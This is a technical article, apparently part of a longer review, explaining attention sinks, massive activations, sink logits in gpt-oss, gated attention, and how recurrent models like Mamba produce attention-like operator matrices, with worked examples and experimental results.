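1. Each token has two coordinates, a number and a tag. The separator starts with the number 0 and a very large negative tag, −s. The others start with a tag of −1.
2. In the first layer, the logit between a number and the separator is s, far higher than between two numbers. The 2 and the 6 therefore attend almost entirely to the separator. The 4 and the 9 come before it and cannot attend to it.
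3. The value matrix reverses the sign of the tag, so the 2 and the 6 each receive about +s. The other tags stay small.
4. In the second layer, the last token attends evenly to all tokens with large tags and averages their numbers, which gives 4.

The proof shows that one choice of weights solves the task this way as s grows, but it does not establish that a trained model has to use the same method.

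Zhang, Khan and Papyan also looked for the mechanism in Microsoft's language model Phi-3 Medium. One head in layer 3 had two sinks, and its outputs formed two groups according to which sink each token attended to. Similar groups were still visible in layer 17, which shows that the tags persist but not that later layers use them.

They then compared ways of compressing the model by half. When the prompt contained no examples, two methods that lost some of the sinks did about as well as a third that kept them, but they fell behind as the number of examples grew. Compression changes much else in a model, so this is only weak evidence about tags. The researchers apply the idea to sinks that appear later in a text and depend on its content, but suspect that older explanations are right about the first token.

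### A common reference point

In another interpretation, which Wang attributes to Ruscio and colleagues (2025), sinks act as a reference frame, a fixed point that gives tokens a shared basis for comparison.

The geometry of attention is consistent with this explanation. Fu and colleagues projected queries and keys into two dimensions for several models. In models with ordinary attention, the queries clustered near the first token's key, and the other keys lay far from it. But the first token's key would also have to match nearly every query if heads only used that token to absorb excess attention, so the plot cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

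### Experiments that separate the explanations

Two interventions are more informative. One sets the first token's value vector to zero, so the head can still attend to it but receives nothing. The other gives each head an extra slot that can take attention but has no value, so the head can abstain without using a real token. The explanations lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | Zero the sink's value | Add an empty slot |
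|---|---|---|
| Nothing to read | Little change | Attention moves to the slot |
| Limiting over-mixing | Little change | Attention moves to the slot |
| Tagging | The tag is lost | The sink remains |
| Reference frame | Unclear | The sink remains |

Fu and colleagues did the first experiment on Qwen3-8B. They zeroed the value either in every head or only in heads whose average attention to the first token was above 0.75:

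| Heads changed | MMLU (general knowledge) | HellaSwag (common sense) | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4 | 75.0 | 70.4 |
| Above 0.75 | 75.5 | 76.3 | 70.4 |
| All | 50.3 | 61.0 | 64.1 |

The model evidently does not need the first token's value in the heads with the strongest lines, as abstention predicts, but it does in at least some of the others. Zeroing the value in all heads lowered one model's MMLU score by 25 points, a large drop, although Fu and colleagues call it negligible. Qwen3-14B lost less, about four points on MMLU and one on average. The weaker sinks may pass on a tag, a reference point or a useful constant, and the experiment cannot show which.

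For the second experiment, Wang trained matched models with and without an empty slot. In the 124-million-parameter model, the slot reduced the first token's share of attention from 6.0% to 0.5%, below the roughly 0.7% it would get if attention were even. The token's value vector also returned to normal length. In the 350-million-parameter model, the first token's share fell from 11.1% to 0.7%. Both models had a slightly lower average loss with the slot, so the first token did not seem to be necessary as a tag or a reference point.

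Leaving the slot empty also mattered. In models with 10 million parameters, Wang compared the empty slot with an extra token, with a learned value, at the start of the text. The empty slot lowered the loss by 0.0185 nats, while the extra token lowered it by only 0.0025, a difference within the variation between training runs.

These results favour abstention as the explanation for the strong line on the first token, but they do not distinguish it from over-mixing. If over-mixing matters, deeper models should abstain more. In Wang's models, the slot's share of attention rose with depth, from 12% at 6 layers to 31% at 12 and 53% at 24, but the deeper models were also wider and trained on more text. Training models that differ only in depth would be a better test.

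The results may not extend fully to large models either. DeepSeek-V4 has such a slot, but Fu and colleagues note that the first token can still receive substantial attention.

### The sink logit in gpt-oss

OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models have this empty slot in every head. The model learns one number per head, the sink logit b, and adds its exponential to the softmax denominator:

```
aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / [ exp(b) + Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ) ]
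```

Here sᵢⱼ is the usual logit between tokens i and j. The slot gets a weight of exp(b) divided by the same denominator. It has no value vector, so the attention it receives adds nothing to the output. Setting b to 0 adds 1 to the denominator, which Evan Miller proposed in 2023 to let heads output nothing.

This is the same as computing ordinary attention and then multiplying the result by a gate. Write Z for Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ), the ordinary denominator. Then

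```
aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (Z + exp(b))
    = [ exp(sᵢⱼ) / Z ] × [ Z / (Z + exp(b)) ]
```

The first bracket is the ordinary attention weight. The second does not depend on j, so it scales the whole row. Dividing its top and bottom by Z gives

```
Z / (Z + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − log Z)) = σ(log Z − b)
```

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is the sigmoid function, which runs from 0 to 1. Since log Z is the logsumexp of the row's logits, the head's output is

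```
output = σ( logsumexp(s) − b ) × ordinary attention output
```

The gate equals one minus the slot's weight. Fu and colleagues derive the same form for an ordinary head that uses the first token as a sink, replacing b with that token's logit and taking the logsumexp over the other tokens. The form is only approximate for such a head because the first token's value is small but not zero.

For example, take a row with logits of 2, 0, 0 and 1, for which Z is 12.11 and log Z is 2.49. In gpt-oss-20b, Wang found average sink logits between 1.1 and 4.1, depending on the layer. At the two ends of this range, the row would be:

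| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Empty slot | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sink logit | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.22 | none | 1 |
| b = 1.1 | 0.49 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| b = 4.1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.83 | 0.17 |

The four tokens keep the same proportions in every row, but with b = 4.1 the head writes only a sixth as much. The absolute level of the logits now matters too. Adding 2 to all four logits changes nothing in ordinary attention, but with b = 4.1 it raises the gate from 0.17 to 0.60. A head can therefore write almost nothing by giving every token a low logit.

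The gate also depends on how many tokens the head can attend to. If all logits are 0, Z equals the number of tokens, so with b = 4.1 the gate is about 0.5 for 60 tokens and 0.94 for 1,000. To keep the gate low on a long text, a head needs lower logits for irrelevant tokens or a higher b. This may be why the sink logits in gpt-oss-20b are larger in layers that attend to the whole text than in those that attend only to recent tokens.

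### When the line vanishes

Wang measured where gpt-oss-20b's attention goes on passages of 1,024 tokens. In the 12 layers that attend only to recent tokens, the slot received 48% of the attention, and the first token received 0.3% of the remainder. In the 12 layers that attend to the whole text, the slot received 34%, and the first token received 6.4% of the remainder. Six of these layers still gave the first token 9% to 17%, but its value vector there was at least as long as a typical one, so the heads in those layers probably read something from it.

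A heatmap of such a model shows little or no vertical line, although its heads put a third to a half of their attention on the slot. The usual Hugging Face code for gpt-oss drops the slot's column after softmax, so the rows of the returned map no longer sum to one. With b = 4.1, the row in the example would sum to 0.17. Software that rescales each row to sum to one would remove even this evidence, making the row identical to one from a head with no sink logit.

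The slot's weight is one minus the sum of the row, so plotting it as an extra column shows how much the head abstains. The top-left cell also shows whether a head has a slot, since it is always 1 in ordinary causal attention but falls below 1 with a slot. The sink ratio does not reveal the slot. It would be close to zero for many heads in gpt-oss-20b, and a reader could wrongly conclude that they never abstain.

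The line can understate how much heads abstain, even in ordinary models. In Wang's 124-million-parameter models, the slot took 31% of attention, about five times as much as the first token had received without it. Part of the difference seems to have come from other tokens with short value vectors. The quarter of tokens with the shortest value vectors received 36% of attention without the slot and 20% with it.

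### Sinks on image tokens

Models that read both images and text turn an image into tokens, and some of these also become sinks. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that such tokens attracted attention whatever the question was about, and that removing them did not harm performance. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) studied ten newer models and found substantial image sinks in seven. The keys of these sinks point in nearly the same direction as the key of the main text sink. In the four affected models that mostly use full attention, giving that key to eight random image tokens drew 91% to 97% of the attention within the image to them. Removing the shared direction from the sinks' keys sent the attention they had received back to the text sink and changed accuracy by at most three points. It changed the attention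 map much more. The brightest image token was never on the object the question asked about before the removal, but afterwards it was in 16% to 72% of images, depending on the model. Gemma-4 was an exception, because most of its layers attend only to nearby tokens and cannot reach the text sink from the question. Its image sinks have value vectors of ordinary size, and removing them changed the output.

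## What do massive activations look like, and do they cause attention sinks?

The token that heads use as an attention sink often has the largest values in the residual stream. In LLaMA2-7B, each token's vector has 4,096 channels. Nearly all the values are around 1 or smaller, but the first token has one of about 2,600, which is called a massive activation. Attention maps show only attention weights, so researchers have to plot the residual stream separately to see massive activations.

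### Two standard plots

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, used two plots that later papers have adopted. The first is a 3D plot of one layer's activations on one short text, with tokens along one axis, channels along the other, and height showing each activation's absolute value. For LLaMA2-7B, the plot looks flat except for up to four spikes. The spikes are in channels 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or newline. A text with neither mark has only two spikes. LLaMA2-13B has spikes only at the first token, while Mixtral-8x7B also has them at words such as "and" and "of".

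The second plot shows how the values change across the layers. It has one line for each of the three largest values and one for the median, averaged over 100 texts of 4,096 tokens. In LLaMA2-7B, the top lines jump at layer 2, stay almost level until layer 30 of 32, and then fall.

Both plots show absolute sizes, so a reader cannot tell that one of LLaMA2-7B's two channels is positive and the other negative. The plot by layer also doesn't show how the other tokens' vectors change. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes an unusual case, Gemma 7B, in which the first token's vector is large from the start and the gap opens because the other tokens' vectors shrink.

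### What counts as massive

Sun, Chen and colleagues loosely define a massive activation as one larger than 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median size in its layer. In one LLaMA2-7B example, the four largest values were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, against a median of 0.2. The fifth was 157, or 785 times the median, so the boundary is not sharp. LLaMA2-13B has a clearer gap, with values of 1,264 and 781 followed by 51.

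The number of tokens that count as having spikes depends heavily on the comparison used. *Mind the Spike* (Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) applied two criteria to image tokens in 25 models that read images and text. Under the 2024 definition, at most 1% of the tokens qualified, and ten of the models had spikes. The other criterion required a token's largest value to be at least 20 times the root mean square of that token's own vector, and between 83% and 100% of image tokens met it in 21 of the 25 models. This second ratio cannot exceed 64 in a vector of 4,096 numbers, however large the spike, and a token with one moderately dominant channel can reach 20.

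Massive activations also differ from outlier features, which Dettmers and colleagues described in 2022. An outlier feature is a channel with large values at many tokens. It would appear as a long ridge on the three-dimensional plot, whereas a massive activation appears as a single spike. Sun, Chen and colleagues looked for outlier features by searching for channels with values above 6 in at least 25% of layers and 6% of tokens, in more than 90 of 100 texts. They found 10 in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none of these channels contained massive activations.

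### Setting them to zero or to their average

To find out whether the values matter, Sun, Chen and colleagues changed them once, in the output of layer 2, and let LLaMA2-7B continue as usual:

| Massive activations | Perplexity on WikiText | Average accuracy on five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% |
| Set to their average over 100 texts | 5.47 | 68.94% |

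Setting the massive activations to zero, at most four per short text, stopped the model from working. Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations did no harm. The results were the same in LLaMA2-13B, where perplexity rose from 4.88 to 5,729 when the massive activations were set to zero but stayed at 4.88 when they were set to their average values.

Zeroing the massive activations pushes the model far from its normal activations, so that result alone would be hard to interpret. The result with averages shows that the later layers need a large number, but that it can be the same for every text. The massive activations therefore act like the bias b in a linear layer Wx + b, which is the same for every input, although the model recomputes them on every text.

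Over 100 texts, the largest activation averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. This looks steady on a plot, but 141 is about 700 times the median activation, so the variation could have carried a lot of information about the text. A plot cannot show whether the model uses that information. Replacing the largest activation with its average showed that the model makes no measurable use of the variation, at least on these tests.

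### How a feed-forward block produces the spike

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (a different Sun) traced the rise and fall of the values to particular blocks in Llama and Qwen models. In LLaMA2-7B, the feed-forward block in layer 2 writes the spike, and the one in layer 31 removes it by adding values of about the same size with the opposite sign. The blocks in between contribute 100 to 1,000 times less to these channels. Each block only adds to the residual stream, so the spike carries through the middle layers and the plot stays level, even though those layers don't keep producing it.

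The feed-forward block in these models computes

```
output = W_down · ( SiLU(W_gate h) ⊙ (W_up h) )
```

where h is the normalised vector of one token and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged. For tokens with a spike, it has little effect, so the block multiplies one linear function of h by another. Every output channel is then a quadratic function of h. In the few channels that spike, a single direction s dominates this function:

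```
output in channel k ≈ λₖ (s · h)² = λₖ · d · cos²(s, h)
```

Here s has length 1, d is the number of channels, the weights determine the constant λₖ, and cos(s, h) is the cosine of the angle between s and h. With 4,096 channels, increasing a token's cosine tenfold, from 0.05 to 0.5, increases the output a hundredfold, from about 10λₖ to 1,024λₖ.

All the spiking channels share nearly the same direction s, which explains why they rise together in fixed proportions. The LLaMA2-7B figures fit this well. The two largest values, 2,622 and 1,547, have a ratio of 1.69. The next two, 802 and 477, probably belong to the same channels at the second spiking token, and their ratio is 1.68.

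The first token can attend only to itself, so an attention block applies the same linear transformation to it in every text, which turns it towards s. Sun, Canziani and colleagues put each of LLaMA2-7B's 32,000 tokens in first position and found that 99.65% spiked. The exceptions were mostly rare characters that had received little training. Full stops and newlines can spike later in a text because in many early heads they attend mainly to themselves, much as the first token does.

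Ngnawé and colleagues tested this direction's role in the ten models with spikes on image tokens. They calculated the direction from the weights and removed only the part of each image token's vector along it, just before the feed-forward block. Spikes disappeared on unaltered images in six models and became 45% to 81% less frequent in the other four. Removing a random direction made no difference, so the results are good evidence that alignment with s causes the spike.

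Eight of the ten models worked almost as before without the spikes on image tokens, giving the same answer to 1,599 of 1,600 yes-or-no questions. On a plot, these spikes look like the ones on text tokens and occur in the same channels, yet removing the text spikes destroyed LLaMA2's performance. The height of a spike therefore does not show how much the model depends on it.

### What normalisation does to the spike

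Before an attention block reads a token's vector, a normalisation step called RMSNorm divides every number by the vector's root mean square. (It also applies learned scales, which one can treat as part of the next weight matrix.) For LLaMA2-7B's average values of 2,557 and −1,507, the root mean square is

```
√( (2,557² + 1,507²) / 4,096 ) ≈ 46.4
```

The other 4,094 channels add almost nothing to this. Dividing by 46.4 gives the first row below. The second row does the same for a token with the smaller pair of spikes, assuming the same signs:

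| Values before | After normalisation | An ordinary 0.2 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 2,557 and −1,507 | 55.1 and −32.5 | 0.004 |
| 802 and −477 | 55.0 and −32.7 | 0.014 |
| No spike, all values ±0.2 | ±1 | 1 |

Normalisation keeps the spike moderate, since no value can exceed √4,096, or 64. It almost erases the ordinary channels, which hold word-specific information. It also turns tokens with spikes of quite different heights into nearly the same vector, because only the ratio between the spikes remains. Sun, Canziani and colleagues confirmed this in LLaMA2-7B, where the cosine similarity between spiking tokens rose to almost 1 after the spike appeared.

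A spike ten times as high would also become 55 and −33. Once a spike dominates its vector, further growth in its plotted height hardly changes the attention block's input.

### From a constant vector to a sink

Only two channels are left, so the token's key is about 55 times one row of W_K minus 33 times another. This key is the same on every text, apart from the rotation for position.

A massive activation gives the token a fixed key in every head, but whether the token becomes a sink in a given head depends on the queries that head's W_Q produces. In some heads, the queries of ordinary tokens are closer to this fixed key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens, so the spiking token gets a higher logit almost regardless of the text. In other heads, the queries match ordinary keys better and no sink forms.

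Sun, Chen and colleagues saw the effect in plots of LLaMA2-7B's logits, averaged over the heads in each layer. From layer 3 onwards, directly after the spikes appear, most logits were negative, but those for the two spiking tokens were slightly positive. Even a modest difference can concentrate attention on one token. For example, if one token has a logit of 1 and 100 others each have −4, softmax gives the first token 60% of the attention.

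They also separated the part of the attention output that came from the spiking tokens. This part was almost identical for every token that attended to them, and similar across texts. The heads thus add a nearly constant vector to their output, which is a second way massive activations act as biases.

### Training models without the spike

This mechanism explains how massive activations can produce sinks, but sinks might also form without them. To test this, Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, usually on 100 billion tokens, and changed one part of the design or training at a time. Their sink ratio uses the common threshold of 0.3 on 64-token texts, but counts a sink on any token in the first half of the text.

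| Change | Largest activation | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| Extra normalisation, with input normalisation only for queries and keys | 92 | 42.0% | 10.0 |
| DynamicTanh instead of RMSNorm | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |
| Attention layers instead of feed-forward blocks | 637 | 73.9% | 10.8 |
| No weight decay | 12,275 | 33.8% | 10.4 |
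| Twice as much training text | 1,848 | 63.3% | 9.5 |
| Loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 38,470 | 13.0% | 10.1 |

Normalising each block's output stops any one block from adding a huge value to the residual stream. DynamicTanh instead limits each number separately, so a spike can no longer shrink the other values and make the vector nearly constant. This removes the benefit of having a spike. With DynamicTanh, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 153, but the sink ratio was higher than in the ordinary model (61% against 46%). The first token was still the sink, so the model must have learned another way to give it a distinctive key.

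A value of 153 would still count as massive under the 2024 definition if the median were about 0.15 or lower. But the 25-fold reduction in the spike did not weaken the sinks, which suggests that they don't depend on its size. The model without feed-forward blocks supports the same conclusion. In that model, large values can still build up gradually without the feed-forward amplifier, although they stay much smaller.

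The last row is the opposite case, with enormous spikes and few sinks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues obtained it by training the model to predict only tokens with at least about 1,000 tokens of context. They conclude that sinks mainly help heads concentrate on nearby text. However, they measured the sink ratio on 64-token texts, and this model was never trained to predict tokens with so little context. Some of the drop in the sink ratio may come from this mismatch, so the result is weaker evidence than the normalisation experiments.

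Some changes increase both attention sinks and massive activations. Enlarging the heads from 8 to 128 dimensions raised the sink ratio from 4.1% to 46.0% and the largest activation from 291 to 3,818. Larger heads have more room to keep the sink's key apart from the others, which would make a fixed key more useful.

### The single-layer account

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that massive activations cause attention sinks. In this account, massive activations arise in one layer, the "Massive Emergence Layer", and the residual stream carries them to all later layers. The first token's representation then points in nearly the same direction on every text, so its key barely varies and heads attend to it too much.

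The two groups largely agree about where the spike starts, and both place it in layer 7 of Qwen3-8B. For Qwen2.5-7B, however, Shi and colleagues name only layer 4, while Sun, Canziani and colleagues found contributions from layers 4 and 5. "A single layer" is therefore a good description of some models but not all.

Shi and colleagues' evidence that sinks come after massive activations is less convincing. It includes attention maps of Qwen3-4B, a model in which the spike appears in layer 7. The maps show a strong sink in layer 8, but layer 7 already has a sink. A layer's attention block runs before its feed-forward block, so the spike written in layer 7 cannot have caused that layer's sink. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the first token's vector had already become rigid. If so, at least some of the sink precedes the massive activation.

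They also set some channels of the first token to zero before they entered the attention blocks, choosing those with the largest learned scales in RMSNorm. Attention to the first token weakened, and accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test rose from 53.8% to 54.3% when they masked a tenth of the channels. This shows that a trained model's sink depends on what the attention block receives from the first token. It does not isolate the effect of the massive activations, because the channels were selected by scale rather than value. When Shi and colleagues masked the channels with the largest values instead, accuracy on a two-choice test fell from 80% to 49%, about chance.

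Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues provide stronger support for the same causal direction. In LLaMA3-8B, they removed what the first layer's feed-forward block adds to the first token and left the rest of the model unchanged. The first token's vector then stayed within twice the length of the others, and the share of heads with a sink in the affected layers fell from at least 85% to zero. But this intervention removes everything the block adds to that token, not just the spike. In a more precise test on Pythia 410M, they limited the largest value, and sinks generally weakened as the limit fell, though not smoothly. In some models, sinks persisted after an ablation similar to the one in LLaMA3-8B.

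These results are compatible with the training experiments. A trained model has learned queries that match the key produced by its spike, so removing the spike can destroy the sink. A model that never had a large spike can learn different queries and keys. Massive activations therefore cause sinks in at least some trained models, but a transformer can learn sinks without them.

Attention to a sink can also cause massive activations. Ngnawé and colleagues found that image tokens which later spike first attend strongly to the sink at the start of the text. Blocking that attention prevented the spike on 75% to 100% of images in nine of the ten models. They also found sinks without massive activations in some models. Molmo2-8B spiked on nearly every image, but only 24% to 34% of its runs with a spike had a sink on an image token.

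### Compression valleys

Massive activations affect another common plot, which shows how varied the token vectors are in each layer. To draw it, researchers stack a text's vectors into a matrix, one row per token, and compute its singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which measure how much the rows extend in different directions. Each squared singular value, divided by the sum of all of them, gives a share pⱼ. The entropy is

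```
H = − Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ
```

Low entropy means a few directions account for nearly everything. In many models, entropy drops sharply in the middle layers and recovers near the end. Researchers call this dip a compression valley.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that one very long vector is enough to produce the valley. If M is the squared length of the first token's vector and R is the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, then

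```
σ₁² ≥ M + αR
```

where α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other vectors align with the first. Even with α = 0, the largest share is at least M/(M + R).

For LLaMA2-7B's spike, M is about 8.8 million. Suppose the text has 999 other tokens whose values are all about 0.2 in size. Each of these tokens has a squared length of about 164, so R is about 164,000. The first direction then accounts for at least 98% of the total, and the entropy is at most 0.31 bits, compared with a possible maximum of about 10.

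In the LLaMA3-8B ablation, removing the spike also removed most of the valley in entropy, which stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. Across the models studied, layer-to-layer changes in the length of the first token's vector correlated at −0.9 with changes in entropy, but at only 0.58 with changes in the share of heads with sinks.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues interpret the valley as the middle of three phases. Early layers mix information between tokens, middle layers compress it, and late layers refine it for the next prediction. In support, they found that simple classifiers worked best on vectors from 25% to 75% of the way through the models, while next-token prediction kept improving to the end. The valley is weak evidence that the model compresses what it knows about the text, because a spike in the first vector would lower the entropy even if all the others stayed the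 same. Plotting the entropy again without the spiking tokens would show whether the other tokens' vectors become less varied.

### Gated attention

Adding a gate to each attention head offers another way to separate the two phenomena. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiplied each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token. The head can then output almost nothing without putting its attention on a sink. In the 15-billion-parameter model, gating reduced the first token's share of all attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. The largest activation, averaged over layers, fell from 1,053 to 94.

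They then varied the gate:

| Gate | Largest activation | Attention to first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,053 | 46.7% | 6.03 |
| On the output, separate for each channel | 94 | 4.8% | 5.76 |
| On the output, one number per head | 98 | 7.3% | 5.79 |
| On the output, shared by all heads | 286 | 30.1% | 5.80 |
| On the value vectors | 125 | 29.7% | 5.82 |
| On the output, the same for every input | 471 | 36.4% | 5.92 |
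| On the output, never below 0.5 | 892 | 45.1% | 5.90 |

Gating the value vectors separates massive activations from attention sinks most clearly. It reduced the largest activation by 88%, almost as much as the best gates did, but the first token still received 29.7% of the attention. Qiu and colleagues conclude that sinks do not require massive activations. They say that attention to the first token was not reduced, but it fell by about a third in their own figures, so the separation is only partial.

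The difference may come from which token controls the gate. A gate on the output depends on the token that is attending, so it can switch the head off for one token and leave it on for another. A gate on a value vector cannot do this because it depends on the token being attended to. Similarly, a gate shared by all heads cannot switch off one head alone, and it also left a large share of attention on the first token. Sun, Canziani and colleagues got a similar result in their 7-billion-parameter models. The sink ratio was 6.4% and the largest activation was 186 with a separate gate for each head, compared with 31.2% and 316 with a single gate for all heads.

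None of these gates removed the sinks while leaving the massive activations in place. The main evidence from training that this can happen is still the model trained only on long contexts.

The effect of a gate also depends on when it is added. Qiu and colleagues trained with gates from the start, and all their gated models had lower perplexity than the model without one. Shi and colleagues added gates to Qwen3-4B only during fine-tuning, and its MMLU score was 49.5%, compared with 53.6% after ordinary fine-tuning. They argue that removing sinks completely is harmful. Together, the two results suggest that removing sinks harms models that have already learned to rely on them.

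### Massive activations in gpt-oss

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found massive activations at the first token, along with a compression valley, in both the 20-billion and the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss models. These models already have the sink logit to absorb unwanted attention, which suggests that massive activations do not exist only to create a place for it. In the 20-billion version, sinks on the first token alternated from layer to layer, probably because the layers limited to recent tokens often cannot reach it.

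They suggest that the models still need a bias. The sink logit has no value vector, so it cannot add a constant to a head's output, but a token with a massive activation can. This fits Wang's finding that the first token has full-length value vectors in some layers of gpt-oss-20b.

An earlier experiment by Sun, Chen and colleagues supports this explanation. They trained small GPT-2 models with an extra slot in every head. When the slot had a learned key and value, the massive activations disappeared and the model predicted text equally well. When both were fixed at zero, so that the slot could absorb attention but add nothing, the massive activations remained. They also remained when the researchers replaced the slot with a learned constant added to each head's output.

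These models were trained on only about 2 billion tokens, and gpt-oss differs from them in many other ways. A direct test would be to train two models with gpt-oss's design that differ only in whether the slot also has a learned value. If the bias explanation is right, only the model without that value should develop massive activations.

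## Do models without standard attention show the same structures?

Recurrent language models carry a fixed-size state through the text instead of comparing every pair of tokens. One can still plot the operator matrix of each layer. These plots also contain diagonals, blocks and vertical lines, though different parts of the model may produce them.

### Unrolling a recurrent layer

A state-space layer handles each channel of the token vectors separately. For one channel, it computes

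```
h_t = A_t h_{t−1} + B_t x_t
y_t = C_t h_t
```

Here x_t is the channel's input at token t, h_t is the state and y_t is the output. A_t controls how much of the old state remains, B_t how the new token enters it, and C_t what the layer reads out. The state starts at zero, so substituting the first line into itself gives, for the third token,

```
y₃ = C₃B₃ x₃ + C₃A₃B₂ x₂ + C₃A₃A₂B₁ x₁
```

Each input passes through every A that comes after it. The operator matrix therefore has the entries

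```
Tᵢⱼ = Cᵢ ( ∏ A_k ) Bⱼ      with k running from j + 1 to i
```

The entries above the diagonal are zero without any mask, because the state contains nothing from later tokens. *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (Ali, Zimerman and Wolf, 2024) derives this matrix for Mamba, a state-space language model from 2023, and compares Cᵢ to a query and Bⱼ to a key. The product that sits between Cᵢ and Bⱼ has no counterpart in ordinary attention, where the logit for two tokens does not directly involve the tokens between them.

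### Fixed and input-dependent operators

Parnichkun, Tumma and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Memory Utilization with Effective State-Size*, write several kinds of layer in the same form:

| Layer | Entry in row i, column j | Does the matrix change with the text? |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | K(i − j) | No |
| Gated convolution | Cᵢ K(i − j) Bⱼ | Yes, through Cᵢ and Bⱼ |
| Linear attention | Cᵢ Bⱼ | Yes |
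| Recurrence, as in Mamba | Cᵢ (∏ A_k) Bⱼ | Yes |
| Softmax attention | softmax of Cᵢ Bⱼ | Yes |

Early state-space models such as S4 use the same A, B and C for every token. The matrix entry for tokens i and j is then C Aⁱ⁻ʲ B, which depends only on the distance between them, so the matrix is exactly Toeplitz. Position encoding gives attention maps only approximate Toeplitz bands, because softmax rescales every row. One plot therefore describes such a channel, whatever the text contains. A long convolution has the same property. In a gated convolution, the diagonals remain but their brightness varies, because Cᵢ scales each row and Bⱼ scales each column.

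Mamba computes A_t, B_t and C_t from the text. Gated linear attention, which adds a learned decay to linear attention, belongs to the same class. The patterns in their matrices can change from one text to the next, as they do in attention maps.

### Four tokens by hand

Suppose that the state is a single number, B and C are always 1, and A is 0.9 at every token. The left-hand matrix below is the result. In the right-hand matrix, A drops to 0.1 at token 3 and is 0.9 elsewhere:

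```
Constant decay              Decay of 0.1 at token 3

1                           1
0.9   1                     0.9   1
0.81  0.9   1               0.09  0.1   1
0.73  0.81  0.9   1         0.08  0.09  0.9   1
```

On the left, each diagonal is constant, at 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. On the right, every path from tokens 1 and 2 to tokens 3 and 4 includes the factor of 0.1. This single forgetting step produces a block-diagonal pattern of two bright triangles, one for tokens 1–2 and one for tokens 3–4, with faint cells between them.

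Forgetting and intra-document masks produce similar-looking triangular blocks. With a mask, the entries outside the triangles are exactly zero, and the blocks appear in every head even before training. With forgetting, those entries are only close to zero, and the blocks depend on the text and may fall in different places in different channels.

Rickenbach, Trisovic and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Level Insights from Eigenvalues across Sequence Models*, measured how often trained models forget in this way by looking at the eigenvalues of A. When A is a single number, its eigenvalue is the decay itself. Values near 1 preserve information for a long time, and values near 0 erase it. S4 and another fixed model, LRU, rarely had values near 0. Mamba-2, the successor to Mamba, had them on tasks that reward selective memory, such as recalling one stored pair among many, but not on a task in which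 every token matters. A fixed model could not produce these blocks even with values near 0, because the same decay would apply at every token and leave only the main diagonal.

In Mamba, a forgetting step also tends to leave a vertical line. The model computes a step size Δ for each token and uses it twice, with A_t = exp(ΔA) and B_t = ΔB. If A is −1, a decay of 0.9 requires a Δ of 0.105 and a decay of 0.1 requires 2.30. Token 3 therefore enters the state 22 times as strongly as the others, and the right-hand matrix becomes

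```
0.11
0.09  0.11
0.01  0.01  2.30
0.01  0.01  2.07  0.11
```

With a linear colour scale, a reader would see only a bright column starting at token 3. Here the column means that the model has discarded the earlier tokens and stored token 3, although it looks like a sink that begins partway through the text.

### Rank as a measure of memory

Parnichkun and colleagues warn that plots of operators often fail to reveal the properties that matter, and they propose a number to go with them. For token i, this number is the rank (how many independent patterns the rows contain) of the rectangle formed by the rows from i downwards and the columns before i, which contains everything that passes from the past to the present. For a fixed operator, the rank equals the size of the smallest state that could do the layer's work. For an input-dependent operator, it is a lower limit on that size.

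In the four-token example, the rectangle at token 3 is the lower-left square. With or without the forgetting step, its second row is 0.9 times its first, so its rank is 1. The forgetting step reduces its singular value, which measures its size, from 1.63 to 0.18. Parnichkun and colleagues therefore also count the singular values above a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.5, the count is 1 for the constant decay and 0 with the forgetting step.

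Rank also limits which stripes can appear in a recurrent channel's map. Copying 50 tokens along a perfect diagonal requires each of 50 rows to read from a different column, which gives a rank of 50. A channel with a state of 16 numbers cannot do this, so its map has to be blurrier. An attention head has no such fixed limit, because its cache grows with the text. Recall depends on more than state size, however. *Transformers are SSMs* (2024), which introduced Mamba-2, reports that Mamba-2 recalled stored pairs much better than the original Mamba even when both had a state size of 16.

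### Why these are not attention maps

The last row of the constant-decay matrix sums to 3.44 instead of 1, so a cell of 0.9 can't be read as 90% of the row's total weight. The row sums also differ, so cells in different rows aren't on the same scale.

Entries can be negative, because Cᵢ and Bⱼ can have opposite signs. A negative entry means the layer subtracts part of the earlier input. Plotting absolute values hides the sign. Averaging across channels can hide more, because entries of 0.8 and −0.8 average to zero even though both channels use the token.

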